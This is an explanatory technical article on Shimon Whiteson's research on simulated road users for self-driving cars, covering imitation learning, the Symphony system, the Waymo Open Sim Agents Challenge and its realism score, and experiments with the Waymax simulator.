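# Shimon Whiteson, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge and the Waymax Simulator

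## 2017 to 2022: learning to simulate human road users

Shimon Whiteson is a professor of computer science at Oxford and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. He works on simulated agents, the computer-controlled cars, cyclists and pedestrians that surround a self-driving car in a driving simulator. He co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the first public benchmark for such agents. He is not an author of Waymax, the simulator Waymo released later that year, but the Waymax paper cites his work. According to his University of Oxford biography, he finished his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2007, spent eight years at the University of Amsterdam and came to Oxford in 2015. He still held both posts when he appeared on Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025).

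A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides how the car moves. Developers train and test planners in simulation because road tests are expensive and dangerous, and because a simulator can run the same scene again with one thing changed. By July 2019, Waymo's software had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo acquires AI-powered simulation startup Latent Logic* (2019). Roads, kerbs and crossings are much easier to simulate than the people who use them, as Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues (2018) found when they copied a Dutch roundabout from satellite images for *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild*. Hand-written models of people take a lot of work, transfer badly to new places and don't capture the variety of human behaviour.

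### A merge with three kinds of neighbour

A Waymo log, which records what every tracked road user did, might show a car on a slip road waiting to merge while another car drives past on the main lane at a steady speed. In simulation, a new planner controlling the merging car might pull in ahead of the other car instead.

The easiest way to simulate the other car is log playback, in which it repeats its recorded movements whatever the planner does. It never yields, so it drives into the back of the merging car, and the test records a collision that most human drivers would have prevented by slowing down. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) found such false alarms when their planner drove slightly slower than the original car had. Playback also hid a real fault in their planner, which had learned to wait for the car behind to move before setting off. The fault appeared only when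 the car behind could react.

A simulation is open-loop if it fixes the agents' whole future in advance, and closed-loop if each agent observes the scene again and reacts at every step. In log playback, the planner may run in closed loop, but the other agents do not.

The usual way to make the neighbours react is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written rule for a car's acceleration. In the form that Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, give, it reads:

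a = A × [1 − (v/V)⁴ − (G/g)²]

Here A is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, V its desired speed, g the gap to the vehicle ahead and G the desired gap. G grows with the car's speed, and grows further when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until v reaches V. When the merging car cuts in, g shrinks at once, and halving g quadruples the last term, which makes the car brake. The IDM car therefore gives way every time. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) calls such agents "easier" because a planner that practises among cars that always stop for it has little incentive to learn to avoid collisions itself.

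But the IDM rule responds only to the vehicle directly ahead. An IDM car doesn't slow for a merging car until that car is in its lane, and it can force its way through a junction. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in eight-second simulations. Their IDM agents never left the road and seldom hit one another, but they collided with the self-driving car at a rate of 2.33%, compared with 1.45% for agents that had learned from data. IDM cars therefore yield too readily only to vehicles already in front of them. The rule is of no use for pedestrians and cyclists. The widely used nuPlan planning benchmark replays their logged movements instead because, as *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains, their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model".

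Human drivers do not always let a merging car in. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) sorted recorded merges by whether the driver on the main lane was "courteous" or "rude". The merging car covered 18.4 metres during the manoeuvre when that driver was courteous and 27.5 metres when the driver was rude. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) found in a controlled experiment that relative speed and position also affect who goes first, so a driver who looks rude in a recording may simply have had the advantage in speed or position.

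Kruse and colleagues tested several planners against a simulated driver who either yielded to the merging car or ignored it. A planner that assumed the driver would cooperate braked hard in 65.2% of the 250 trials with an uncooperative driver. One that watched the other car and revised its estimate of the driver's cooperativeness did not brake hard in any trial.

### Learning from recorded drivers

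Whiteson's approach is imitation learning, which trains a model to act as people did in recorded examples. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, each example pairs a state (where everyone is, how fast they are moving, what the road looks like) with the action the human took next. Training adjusts the model to give the recorded action the highest possible probability in each state.

Small errors can compound when the model drives. Suppose it steers a few centimetres too far to the right. The drivers in the log mostly kept to the middle of the lane, so the model was trained on few examples of a car in that position and is a little more likely to err again. The second error takes it somewhere even less familiar. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the model reaches when it drives. In the worst case, the accumulated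 error grows with the square of the length of the drive, so doubling the length of a simulation can quadruple the error.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) deals with the problem by letting the model drive during training. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish states and actions in the log from those in the simulation. The driving model earns a reward when the discriminator fails to recognise its behaviour as simulated. The two train in alternation, so as the discriminator improves, the driving has to become more like the recordings. Because the model encounters the situations its own mistakes lead to, it learns to recover from them, and the worst-case error grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. A later variant, model-based GAIL (MGAIL), uses a simulator whose equations the training software can differentiate. The software can therefore calculate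 directly how to change each action to make the discriminator less likely to classify it as simulated.

In *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Bronstein, Palatucci, Whiteson and colleagues trained planners on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and tested them on 82,198 ten-second segments. With a route to follow, the behavioural-cloning planner collided in 4.60% of segments, compared with 0.77% for a planner that combined cloning with MGAIL.

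### Latent Logic

Whiteson and his colleague João Messias founded Latent Logic in 2017 as a spin-out from Oxford's computer science department. SiliconANGLE reported that they first meant to build robots for care facilities and then turned to driving. The company supplied "virtual humans" for other firms' simulators. It promised agents "indistinguishable" from the people they imitated, according to an archived copy of its website quoted in *Waymo buys Latent Logic for simulation of human behavior* (Crowe, 2019).

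The technical work behind that promise was more modest. Behbahani and colleagues took 850 minutes of video from a single traffic camera above a roundabout in Purmerend, in the Netherlands. The team came from Latent Logic and two universities, and included both of the company's founders. Their software detected road users, used a satellite image to convert their positions in the picture into positions on the ground, and tracked them from frame to frame. This produced about 10,000 car trajectories. The method was appealing because it was cheap, since it used an existing camera and recorded ordinary traffic.

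Plain GAIL did badly on this data. An untrained model that controls a car from the start soon reaches situations no human was ever in. The discriminator then rejects everything the model does, so the model gets no signal about how to improve. The team's remedy, Horizon GAIL, places the simulated car at a point on a recorded trajectory and lets it drive for one step at first, adding a step after every 100 rounds of training. In tests where the model drove every car on the roundabout, Horizon GAIL matched the recorded speeds and positions more closely than behavioural cloning or two older forms of GAIL, and its cars crashed less. Cloning, helped by the abundance of data, did better than both older forms, although its cars drifted off plausible paths over time.

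All of this work modeled cars at one roundabout, with pedestrians and cyclists replayed from logs. The team also removed every trajectory that contained a collision, reasonably assuming it was a tracking error, so the training data had no crashes for a model to imitate.

Waymo announced on 12 December 2019 that it was buying Latent Logic for an undisclosed sum. The founders, the chief executive Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes and much of the technical staff stayed in Oxford, which became Waymo's first European engineering hub. Whiteson said in the University of Oxford's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles*, "In just two years, we have made significant progress in using imitation learning ...". The acquisition also gave his team the sensor recordings of Waymo's fleet, a far larger source of examples than traffic cameras.

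### Symphony

The main result of the first years at Waymo was a system named *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), with Whiteson among the paper's four senior authors. The team observed that agents trained by cloning or GAIL still crashed or left the road far too often, so they kept the trained model and corrected it while the simulation runs.

Each simulation starts from a moment in a log. By default the learned model drives two vehicles, the self-driving car and one that interacts with it (in a merge, the car it is merging with), and everyone else follows the log. Symphony runs several simulated continuations of the scene, called rollouts, in parallel, with four in training and 16 in testing. A discriminator scores how realistic the driving is at every 0.2-second step. Every ten steps, or two seconds, Symphony adds up each learned vehicle's worst score in each rollout, deletes the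 worse half of the rollouts and replaces them with copies of the better half. In the cloning version, the surviving rollouts also serve as extra training data, so the model gradually comes to need less of this pruning.

Pruning reduces diversity. If left turns are easier to simulate convincingly than right turns, each round of pruning removes mostly rollouts with right turns, and after a few rounds nearly every car turns left. Igl and colleagues found that right turns became too rare with pruning alone. They fixed this by adding a separate model, trained on how often recorded drivers took each route. It draws a route at the start, and the driving model must follow it. All the parallel rollouts of a scene share that route, so the discriminator cannot favour one turn over another.

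The team tested every combination of these parts on two datasets. One was Waymo's own, with 1.1 million segments for training and 10,000 for testing. The other had 64,500 segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), Waymo's public collection of recorded traffic scenes. It was harder because Waymo had selected its scenes for merges, lane changes and turns at intersections. In the table, the collision rate is the share of ten-second segments in which a learned vehicle hit something, and off-road time is the share of time learned vehicles spent off the road. Turn mismatch compares the curvature of the lanes that simulated and recorded drivers chose wherever the road branched. Lower values are better for every measure, and a turn mismatch of zero would be a perfect match.

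| Method | Waymo's own data: collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Turn mismatch (×10⁻³) | WOMD: collisions (%) | Off-road (%) | Turn mismatch (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log playback | 0.99 | 0.40 | – | 3.04 | 0.96 | – |
| Cloning | 16.65 | 2.16 | 2.82 | 24.65 | 2.75 | 1.32 |
| Cloning + routes | 17.25 | 1.69 | 1.38 | 23.27 | 2.40 | 3.50 |
| Cloning + pruning | 1.84 | 0.35 | 5.28 | 4.94 | 1.23 | 5.84 |
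| Cloning + pruning + routes | 1.80 | 0.34 | 1.24 | 4.86 | 1.30 | 2.82 |
| MGAIL | 5.34 | 0.83 | 1.88 | 9.48 | 1.62 | 4.14 |
| MGAIL + routes | 4.16 | 0.76 | 1.55 | 7.39 | 1.65 | 3.88 |
| MGAIL + pruning | 2.97 | 0.72 | 4.14 | 4.36 | 1.22 | 5.42 |
| MGAIL + pruning + routes | 2.40 | 0.70 | 2.35 | 4.89 | 1.65 | 2.80 |

Pruning cut the cloned model's collisions by a factor of nine on Waymo's own data and five on WOMD. The logs also show some collisions, mostly because tracking errors and box-shaped outlines make vehicles appear to touch. Pruning also roughly doubled the turn mismatch on the first dataset and more than quadrupled it on the second. Adding routes removed this increase entirely on Waymo's data but only partly on WOMD, where plain cloning still had the most realistic mix of turns, although it crashed in a quarter of all scenes.

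In 2022 the method still had limits in harder settings. When the team doubled the length of the simulation to 20 seconds, cloning with pruning and routes led to collisions in 7.76% of segments. With eight learned vehicles instead of two, the figure was 5.18%. Pruning without routes led to fewer collisions in both settings, 6.05% and 4.17%, so adding routes made the traffic more varied but also somewhat less safe. Symphony's measure of diversity recorded where drivers turned but not how often they gave way, which is what the merging example depends on. Igl and colleagues left a measure of passing and yielding to future work.

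Waymo's researchers were already using such agents to test planners. Bronstein and colleagues took 4,406 crowded scenes, gave the planner a different route from the one in the log, and had a version of the Symphony agent control the eight nearest road users. Their best planner's collision rate fell from 14.09% under log playback to 7.27% with these agents. Many of the playback collisions were probably false alarms like those reported in SimNet. But the drop doesn't prove that the new agents were realistic, because agents that yielded more than real people do would also have reduced collisions.

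### Realistic paths, wrong frequencies

*Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023), on which Whiteson is the last author, addresses this problem and distinguishes three standards. An agent is realistic if each path it produces is one a human might have taken. It achieves coverage if it produces every kind of path that humans take. It has distributional realism if it produces each kind as often as humans do. Suppose seven in ten drivers would let the merging car in. A simulator in which everyone yields is realistic, and one in which half yield also has coverage, but a planner tested in either would face drivers who yield at the wrong rate.

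Drawing a goal first, as Symphony does, helps a simulator match how often drivers make different choices, but a route describes only where a driver is heading. To capture driving style too, researchers had let a network infer a driver's "type" from the whole recorded trajectory, which can leak information about the future into the type. For example, if a car is waiting at a red light, its recorded future shows when the light turned green, and the inferred type can include that. In training the type always agrees with the light, so the model can learn to rely on the type and ignore the light. In a new simulation the future is unknown, so the software draws a type at random, and the car may set off on red. In a simplified version of the problem, where the light is red half the time, such a model disregards the light half the time, however rarely the recorded drivers did.

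The remedy, Robust Type Conditioning, draws some of the types at random during training as well. Those cases have no recorded path to copy, so a discriminator judges whether the driving looks real, and a car that runs a red light because of its type does not. On WOMD, the uncorrected model collided in 35.08% of segments. The two corrected versions collided in 4.23% and 4.21%, compared with 5.39% for MGAIL and 6.39% for MGAIL with Symphony's routes but without its pruning. The corrected version that did better on turns had a turn mismatch of 0.43, compared with 1.32 for MGAIL. Both corrected versions came closer than MGAIL to the distances that recorded drivers covered.

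A common way of scoring such models would not have revealed most of this. It measures the distance between the log and the closest of 16 rollouts of a scene. On that measure, the model that crashed in more than a third of all segments tied for first place, at 1.12 metres. Igl and colleagues preferred to compare frequencies, but only as totals across the dataset, so a simulator could match the share of drivers who yield while making the wrong drivers yield. They left for later work a stricter standard, conditional distributional realism, which would also require the right drivers to yield.

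## Spring 2023: the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge and its measure of realism

On 16 March 2023 Waymo opened a public competition that scored simulators scene by scene, so it mattered which drivers yielded as well as how many. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules and the first results. It appeared in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Whiteson is the tenth of its twelve authors, all Waymo employees. Five of them, including Whiteson, had also worked on Symphony. The paper does not list individual contributions, so Whiteson's share of the work is unknown.

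Until then, each research group had measured its simulated agents in its own way. Montali and colleagues compared 13 earlier evaluation methods and found little agreement among them.

### The task and its rules

For each scene in the WOMD test set, entrants receive a map, the traffic signals and about one second of everyone's movements, recorded every tenth of a second. They have to simulate the next eight seconds in 80 steps. The simulation must include every car, cyclist and pedestrian present when it starts, up to 128 per scene, including the self-driving car. Waymo asks for 32 rollouts of each scene, so a full entry covering all 44,920 test scenes contains about 1.4 million simulations. Waymo keeps the recorded futures of the test scenes secret.

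The challenge represents road users as boxes moving over a map, without camera or lidar images. Entrants upload the position and heading of each box at each step, but not their software. Waymo does not enforce physical limits on motion, so a simulated car can slide sideways, but the entry loses points for unrealistic movement.

Waymo does require entrants to run the simulation in closed loop, with every agent choosing its next move at each of the 80 steps. In the merging example, a model that generates all eight seconds at once can produce a convincing scene in which the driver on the main lane slows down in time, but only because the model planned both cars' movements together. If a new planner makes the merging car pull in two seconds earlier, the driver still follows the original plan, as if the simulation were playing back a log.

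Entrants must also keep the model of the self-driving car separate from the model of everyone else. Montali and colleagues express this as a product:

q(next positions | past) = π(self-driving car's next position | past) × q(everyone else's next positions | past)

The model for the self-driving car and the model for the other road users have access to the same past, but neither has access to the other's next move. If one model chose all the moves together, a neighbour could brake because the model had already chosen to have the self-driving car pull in, which no real driver could know. It would also be impossible to replace the self-driving car's planner separately. Waymo's official task page, *Sim Agents*, gives this need for replacement as the reason for the rule, saying that the simulated traffic should "in principle" work with new releases of the self-driving car's software. The rule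 still allows one model to control all the other road users jointly.

Entrants in the challenge simulate the self-driving car as well as the other road users, and Waymo scores them all by how closely they resemble the recording. The challenge never replaces the simulated car with a different planner, so the other agents only encounter a car that drives roughly as Waymo's did in the recording. The rules are meant to produce agents that react realistically to a planner that drives differently, but a good score is no direct evidence that they would.

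### Scoring many rollouts against one recording

Collision rate alone is a poor measure of quality, because a simulator in which nobody moves has no collisions. Distance from the recorded path is also a poor measure. At a junction where a driver could reasonably turn or go straight on, the log contains only one driver's choice, and a simulated driver who makes the other choice ends up far from the recorded path. Counting only the closest of several rollouts allows for this but ignores the rest. *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023), which describes the winning entry, reproduces a leaderboard that shows this problem. The entry QCNeXt came closest to the recorded paths, with an average error of 1.08 metres in its best rollouts, but ranked seventh of nine for realism.

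Montali and colleagues instead asked how probable each simulator made the events that really happened. Their ideal score is an average over N scenes:

L = (1/N) × Σ log q(recorded future | recorded past)

Here q is the probability that the simulator assigns to the recorded future, and a higher L is better. Each scene has only one recording, but over many scenes the average is highest when the simulator's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose again that seven in ten drivers yield in a certain kind of merge. A simulator that gives yielding a probability of 0.7 averages 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or −0.61. One that gives it 0.5 averages −0.69. One in which everybody yields gives zero probability to three recordings in ten, so its average is minus infinity.

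Waymo cannot calculate L directly. A whole scene contains too many numbers, and many simulators can produce rollouts but cannot report how probable a given future is. The challenge therefore estimates probabilities from the 32 rollouts, one simple measurement at a time:

1. Waymo takes nine measurements of each agent, in the rollouts and in the recording. Four describe its motion: speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration. Three describe its relations with others: the distance to the nearest object, whether it collided, and the time until it would hit the vehicle it is following if both kept their speed. The last two are its distance from the road edge and whether it left the road.
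2. The simulated values go into a histogram for each agent and measurement. Collision and road departure have one yes-or-no value per rollout, so 32 in all. The other seven have a value at every step, and the histogram pools all 80 steps of all 32 rollouts, or 2,560 values.
3. Waymo adds a "pseudocount" of 0.1 to every bin before turning the counts into probabilities. Without it, a single recorded value that no rollout had reached would have a probability of zero and wipe out the agent's whole score.
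4. For the seven measurements that change over time, the score is m = exp[(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ)], where xₜ is the recorded value at step t, p its probability in the histogram and T the number of steps. Averaging the logs limits the damage from one bad step. If a real car briefly reached a speed that appeared in none of the rollouts, that step would multiply its speed score by about 0.88, compared with a step the simulator had predicted with certainty.
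5. The composite score is a weighted average of the nine results over all the scenes. Collisions and road departures count double, "in the interest of promoting safety". The published scores fit weights of 0.18 for each of these two and 0.09 for each of the others, so the two together make up more than a third of the total.

Symphony's measure of diversity compared totals across a whole dataset, so wrong turns in different scenes could cancel out. In the challenge, each wrong turn lowers the score for the scene where it happens. Montali and colleagues had also tried comparing speeds and other motion features across a whole dataset, and found that this did little to distinguish good simulators from bad ones.

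None of the nine measurements records who gave way to whom. Yielding affects the score only through its traces in speeds, distances and collisions.

### What a perfect copy scores

Suppose a car collides in 2 of the 32 rollouts and the real car did not collide. The "no collision" bin holds 30 rollouts and the other bin holds 2. With a pseudocount of 0.1 added to each bin, the likelihood is 30.1/32.2, or about 0.93. If the real car had collided, the same rollouts would score 2.1/32.2, or about 0.07. A rollout counts once no matter how many times the car hits something. Cornelisse confirmed this in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, an independent analysis of the score, by adding artificial collisions to recorded trajectories. The exact pseudocount hardly matters here. Emerge Lab, which maintains the PufferDrive driving simulator, uses 0.001 for yes-or-no measurements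 in its version of the scoring code, which changes the first likelihood from 0.93 to 0.94.

Speed behaves differently. If a car drives slowly for four seconds and fast for four, and a simulator copies it perfectly in all 32 rollouts, half of the 2,560 pooled speeds fall in the slow bin and half in the fast one. The recorded speed then has a probability of about 0.5 at every step, so the score is about 0.5. No simulator can do better on this car. A simulator that reversed the order, fast first and then slow, would score the same, because the histogram contains no information about time.

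The histograms appear to pool values over both time and rollouts, although Waymo describes them as built "at each step for each object". The mathematical appendix to *SceneDiffuser* (2024), a paper on a later simulator, describes this pooling, and so does Cornelisse. Emerge Lab's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, a re-implementation that keeps the original logic, also ignores the order of the steps by default. When its developers switched to a separate histogram for each step, the motion scores of the recorded trajectories rose to almost 1. The challenge's own results also suggest pooling, because 32 exact copies of the recordings scored only 0.561 on speed and 0.329 on acceleration, whereas separate histograms would have given them scores close to 1.

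Exact copies of the recorded driving get a composite score of only 0.722 under the corrected scoring that Waymo introduced in December 2023. They lose almost nothing on collisions and road departures, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the seven measurements that vary over time. The highest achievable score also differs from scene to scene, because a simulator can score almost 1 for the speed of a parked car but not for the speed of a car in stop-and-go traffic, however good the simulator is.

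Ignoring time has an advantage because a simulated driver who brakes half a second later than the real one is just as humanlike. But timing can decide whether a merge is safe. A driver who slows down just before the other car pulls in can have the same distribution of speeds as one who slows down just after. If the late driver avoids a collision, the only penalty for the delay comes from the distance and time-to-collision measurements, which also pool all the steps.

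### The 2023 results

Ten teams made 24 submissions on the test set before the competition closed on 23 May. Most adapted forecasting models, which predict where road users will go but do not normally take their own earlier predictions as input.

Wang and colleagues, from the company Pegasus, won the challenge with MVTE. At each step their model predicts one second of movement for each agent, carries out the first tenth of a second, discards the rest and predicts again. It was the only entry that had also trained in closed loop. MVTE consists of three versions of a simpler model, MVTA, and picks one at random for each rollout to make the futures more varied.

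The table gives the original scores, which Waymo used for the final ranking. For comparison, Montali and colleagues ran Wayformer, a forecasting model, in four ways, replanning either twice or ten times a second and either repeating its most probable future 32 times or drawing varied ones. The constant-velocity agent keeps its last speed and heading. The four middle columns are likelihoods, and the last column is the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest rollout.

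| Simulator | Speed | Nearest object | Collision | Road departure | Composite | Closest rollout (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.325 | 0.163 | 50.71 |
| Constant velocity | 0.074 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.325 | 0.238 | 7.92 |
| Wayformer, identical, 10 plans/s | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.249 | 0.246 | 0.291 | 6.82 |
| Wayformer, varied, 10 plans/s | 0.233 | 0.241 | 0.386 | 0.352 | 0.365 | 5.76 |
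| Wayformer, identical, 2 plans/s | 0.331 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.547 | 0.425 | 2.50 |
| CAD | 0.346 | 0.330 | 0.311 | 0.540 | 0.432 | 2.32 |
| MTR+++ | 0.412 | 0.346 | 0.414 | 0.577 | 0.470 | 1.68 |
| Wayformer, varied, 2 plans/s | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.403 | 0.589 | 0.472 | 1.69 |
| MVTA | 0.437 | 0.373 | 0.436 | 0.629 | 0.509 | 1.87 |
| MVTE | 0.443 | 0.382 | 0.451 | 0.641 | 0.517 | 1.68 |
| Recorded truth | 0.561 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 0.00 |

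Varied rollouts raised Wayformer's composite score from 0.425 to 0.472 when it planned twice a second, and from 0.291 to 0.365 when it planned ten times a second. A simulator that repeats one future 32 times assigns almost no probability to any other, so it scores badly whenever the real driver did something different.

On 5 December 2023 Waymo corrected how it computed collisions and road departures, according to its *Sim Agents (v0)* page, which preserves the original leaderboard. The score of the winner, MVTE, rose from 0.517 to 0.645 and the constant-velocity agent's from 0.238 to 0.287, while the score of the recorded truth fell from 0.765 to 0.722. The gap between MVTE and the truth shrank from 0.248 to 0.077 without any change to the agents. Montali and colleagues had taken the original scores to show much room for improvement in how agents interact, above all in collisions and the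 distance to the nearest object, but some of that apparent weakness came from how the scores were computed.

Wayformer scored much worse when it replanned more often. On the corrected scale, the version with identical rollouts fell from 0.575 at two plans a second to 0.338 at ten. Wayformer had trained in open loop, on recorded histories, and at ten plans a second it started from its own output 80 times per simulation instead of 16, which made covariate shift worse. A team with a forecasting model could therefore score higher by letting its agents react less often than the rules required.

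### Pruned collisions and rules checked by hand

Several teams removed collisions from their simulations. MTR+++, which came second, takes six candidate paths for each agent and searches for a combination in which no two agents collide. The team's report, *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), tests this step separately on 287 validation scenes. CAD generates a complete future, throws it away if it contains a collision and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

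Montali and colleagues accepted that people prefer simulations without crashes, but objected that real traffic has crashes and close calls. Some drivers are distracted, and a bad planner should collide with simulated agents in some situations. Pruning can hide those collisions. If a new planner merges so late that it causes a crash in half of all rollouts, a simulator that discards every crash keeps only the other half, and the planner looks safe.

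The scoring formula encourages this. The ideal score averages log probabilities over scenes, but the composite converts each scene's result back into a probability before averaging. Suppose one car in a hundred really collides in a certain kind of scene. Without pseudocounts, a simulator with the correct collision rate gets an average collision likelihood of 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.980, while one with no collisions gets 0.990. The ideal score would favour the simulator with the correct rate.

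The recordings do little to offset this, because WOMD has few examples of rare and dangerous driving. In a random sample of 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%, and judged that the collisions were almost certainly labelling errors. An agent that reproduces these events gains points for copying tracking errors. Montali and colleagues suggested searching real driving for more close calls and collisions, or generating difficult starting positions artificially.

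Entrants uploaded finished movements, so Waymo could not observe how an entry had produced them, and the organisers relied on each team's report. They acknowledged that the rules were "subtle" and that several entries did not comply. MTR+++ took second place despite breaking both of the main rules: it made a new plan only every two seconds and did not separate the self-driving car from the other traffic. CAD did separate them, but it generated all eight seconds at once. For future challenges, Montali and colleagues planned to have teams submit their software instead, so that Waymo could enforce the rules automatically and run the agents alongside planners they had not encountered before.

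## Autumn 2023: the Waymax simulator and what its experiments showed

Waymo released Waymax on 19 October 2023, five months after the first challenge closed (Waymo, 2023). The challenge scored simulated traffic, while Waymax lets researchers train or test their own planner in traffic it simulates. Whiteson is not an author of the Waymax paper, which has 21 authors from Waymo and Google DeepMind, or of Fu and colleagues' web page for the simulator. Six of his eleven co-authors on the challenge paper are authors of both.

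Whiteson's link to Waymax is indirect. Fu and colleagues cite Symphony and his 2022 planning paper with Bronstein as examples of closed-loop training, and they define a route much as the planning paper did. A Waymo tutorial explains how to produce a challenge entry with Waymax. Its example agent keeps its initial speed and course, so all 32 rollouts of a scene are identical. The example demonstrates the file format and would score badly. Waymo accepts rollouts from any simulator.

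### From a recording to a simulation

Waymax loads a nine-second scene from WOMD. As in the challenge, road users are boxes on a map of road and lane lines, with no camera or lidar data, so by default the planner receives everyone's exact position. The first second comes from the log. After that, the user's planner usually controls the self-driving car, and the other objects can follow log playback, IDM or a model the user supplies. IDM cars keep to their recorded paths and change only their speed.

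The simulation advances a tenth of a second at a time. A function called "step" takes the current state of the scene and everyone's actions, and returns the next state, the planner's new observation and a set of metrics. An action can be a direct change of position and heading, which works for any road user. For vehicles it can also be an acceleration a and a steering curvature κ, which Waymax converts into movement with a "bicycle" model. For a car moving at speed v, one step of length t gives:

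distance = v × t + ½ × a × t²

new speed = v + a × t

change of heading = κ × distance

A car that brakes at 3 m/s² from 10 m/s travels 0.985 metres in one step and slows to 9.7 m/s. If it is also turning on a circle with a radius of 10 metres, κ is 0.1 per metre and the car turns by about 5.6 degrees. The model ignores friction.

The user's program stores the state between steps, so it can return to an earlier moment and try something else. In the merging example, a researcher could save the scene just before the slip road ends, have the planner pull in ahead in one run and wait in another, and compare the results.

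Most of Waymax's metrics measure how well a planner drives, unlike the challenge's composite score. Waymax counts a collision whenever the bounding boxes of two objects overlap when seen from above, but it does not record who caused it. Other metrics record whether the car left the road or its route, and whether its motion counted as impossible for a real car, defined as an acceleration above 6 m/s² or a curvature above 0.3 per metre. Route progress is the distance the planner covers along the route as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered, so it can exceed 100%. Waymax also measures how far the car strays from its recorded path.

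Waymax finds the routes by tracing every legal path from the car's starting point and marking those that follow the same road as the recorded drive. When Fu and colleagues gave these routes to a behavioural-cloning planner, the share of scenes in which it left its route fell from 2.31% to 0.96%. Its collision rate fell only from 4.92% to 4.59%, little more than the variation between training runs.

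### Why speed matters

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error, with rewards and penalties in place of human examples, and it takes a very large number of trials. The simulator often runs on an ordinary processor and the planner's neural network on a graphics chip (GPU), so the computer must copy data between them at every step. Waymax avoids this copying because its developers wrote it in JAX, a programming library whose compiler can combine simulation and training into one program that runs entirely on the GPU.

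GPUs are also good at doing many similar calculations at once. In the paper's tests, one step of one scene took 131 milliseconds on a workstation processor and 0.75 milliseconds on an Nvidia V100 GPU. The GPU advanced 16 scenes together by one step in 2.48 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning planner for 30 million steps. At these speeds, the simulation alone would take about 45 days on the processor, one scene at a time, and less than 80 minutes on the GPU in batches of 16.

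The GPU's speed advantage depends on the processor it is compared with. A full eight-second rollout took about 10 seconds on the workstation, but only 1.2 seconds on a newer server processor in a second test. The GPU took 0.04 seconds in that test, so it was about 30 times faster, compared with 180 times in the first.

A machine with eight GPUs could run all of the roughly 44,000 scenes in the WOMD validation set in under two minutes. That figure matches the team's timings for a controller that repeats the recorded driver's actions, so a planner with a large neural network would take longer.

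### A planner that relied on others to brake

The experiment that matters most for safety tested whether a planner trained in one kind of traffic could cope with another. Fu and colleagues used DQN, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward consisted only of penalties for colliding and leaving the road. One version of the planner trained among IDM cars and the other among cars in log playback, and the team tested each in both kinds of traffic. The table gives averages over three training runs and the variation between them.

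| Trained among | Tested among | Collisions (% of scenes) | Off-road (% of scenes) | Route progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | IDM | 6.50 ± 0.31 | 3.74 ± 0.90 | 178 ± 6 |
| IDM | Playback | 25.15 ± 0.76 | 4.91 ± 0.41 | 163 ± 5 |
| Playback | IDM | 4.91 ± 0.70 | 4.31 ± 1.09 | 215 ± 38 |
| Playback | Playback | 8.67 ± 0.97 | 5.16 ± 1.00 | 194 ± 27 |

The planner trained among IDM cars collided almost four times as often when the other cars no longer yielded to it. Fu and colleagues believe it had learned to rely on them to brake.

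Two other results in the table fit this explanation. The planner left the road only slightly more often among playback cars, so its steering had not become much worse. The version trained among playback cars also did better even in IDM traffic, which it had never trained in. But the team did not report what happened in individual crashes, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

### How many of the collisions were real?

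Some of the playback collisions were probably false alarms like those in *SimNet*. False alarms become more common as the planner moves away from the recorded path, and the DQN planners strayed about 10 metres on average in IDM traffic, compared with 2.26 metres for the best behavioural-cloning planner. The 25.15% is therefore not an estimate of how often the planner would crash on a real road, and neither is the 6.50%, because IDM cars brake for mistakes that a distracted human might not notice.

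The planner trained with playback gives a rough idea of how much playback inflates collision rates. Its rate was 3.8 percentage points higher in playback than in IDM traffic, while the IDM-trained planner's rate was 18.7 points higher. If playback added the same number of false collisions for both, most of the larger increase would come from the IDM-trained planner's own driving errors. But the playback-trained planner had probably learned to keep out of the way of playback cars, so the IDM-trained planner could have had more false collisions.

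*V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on this point. The team at the car-parts maker Valeo built training and testing tools on top of Waymax and added a measure of at-fault collisions, which excludes unavoidable ones such as being hit from behind. Under playback, a rule-based planner called PDM collided in 4.70% of scenes but was at fault in only 1.11%. A planner trained with PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, collided in 7.81% and was at fault in 5.57%. This means 76% of PDM's collisions were not its fault, compared with 29% of the PPO planner's, so no fixed correction can turn a playback collision rate into a real one.

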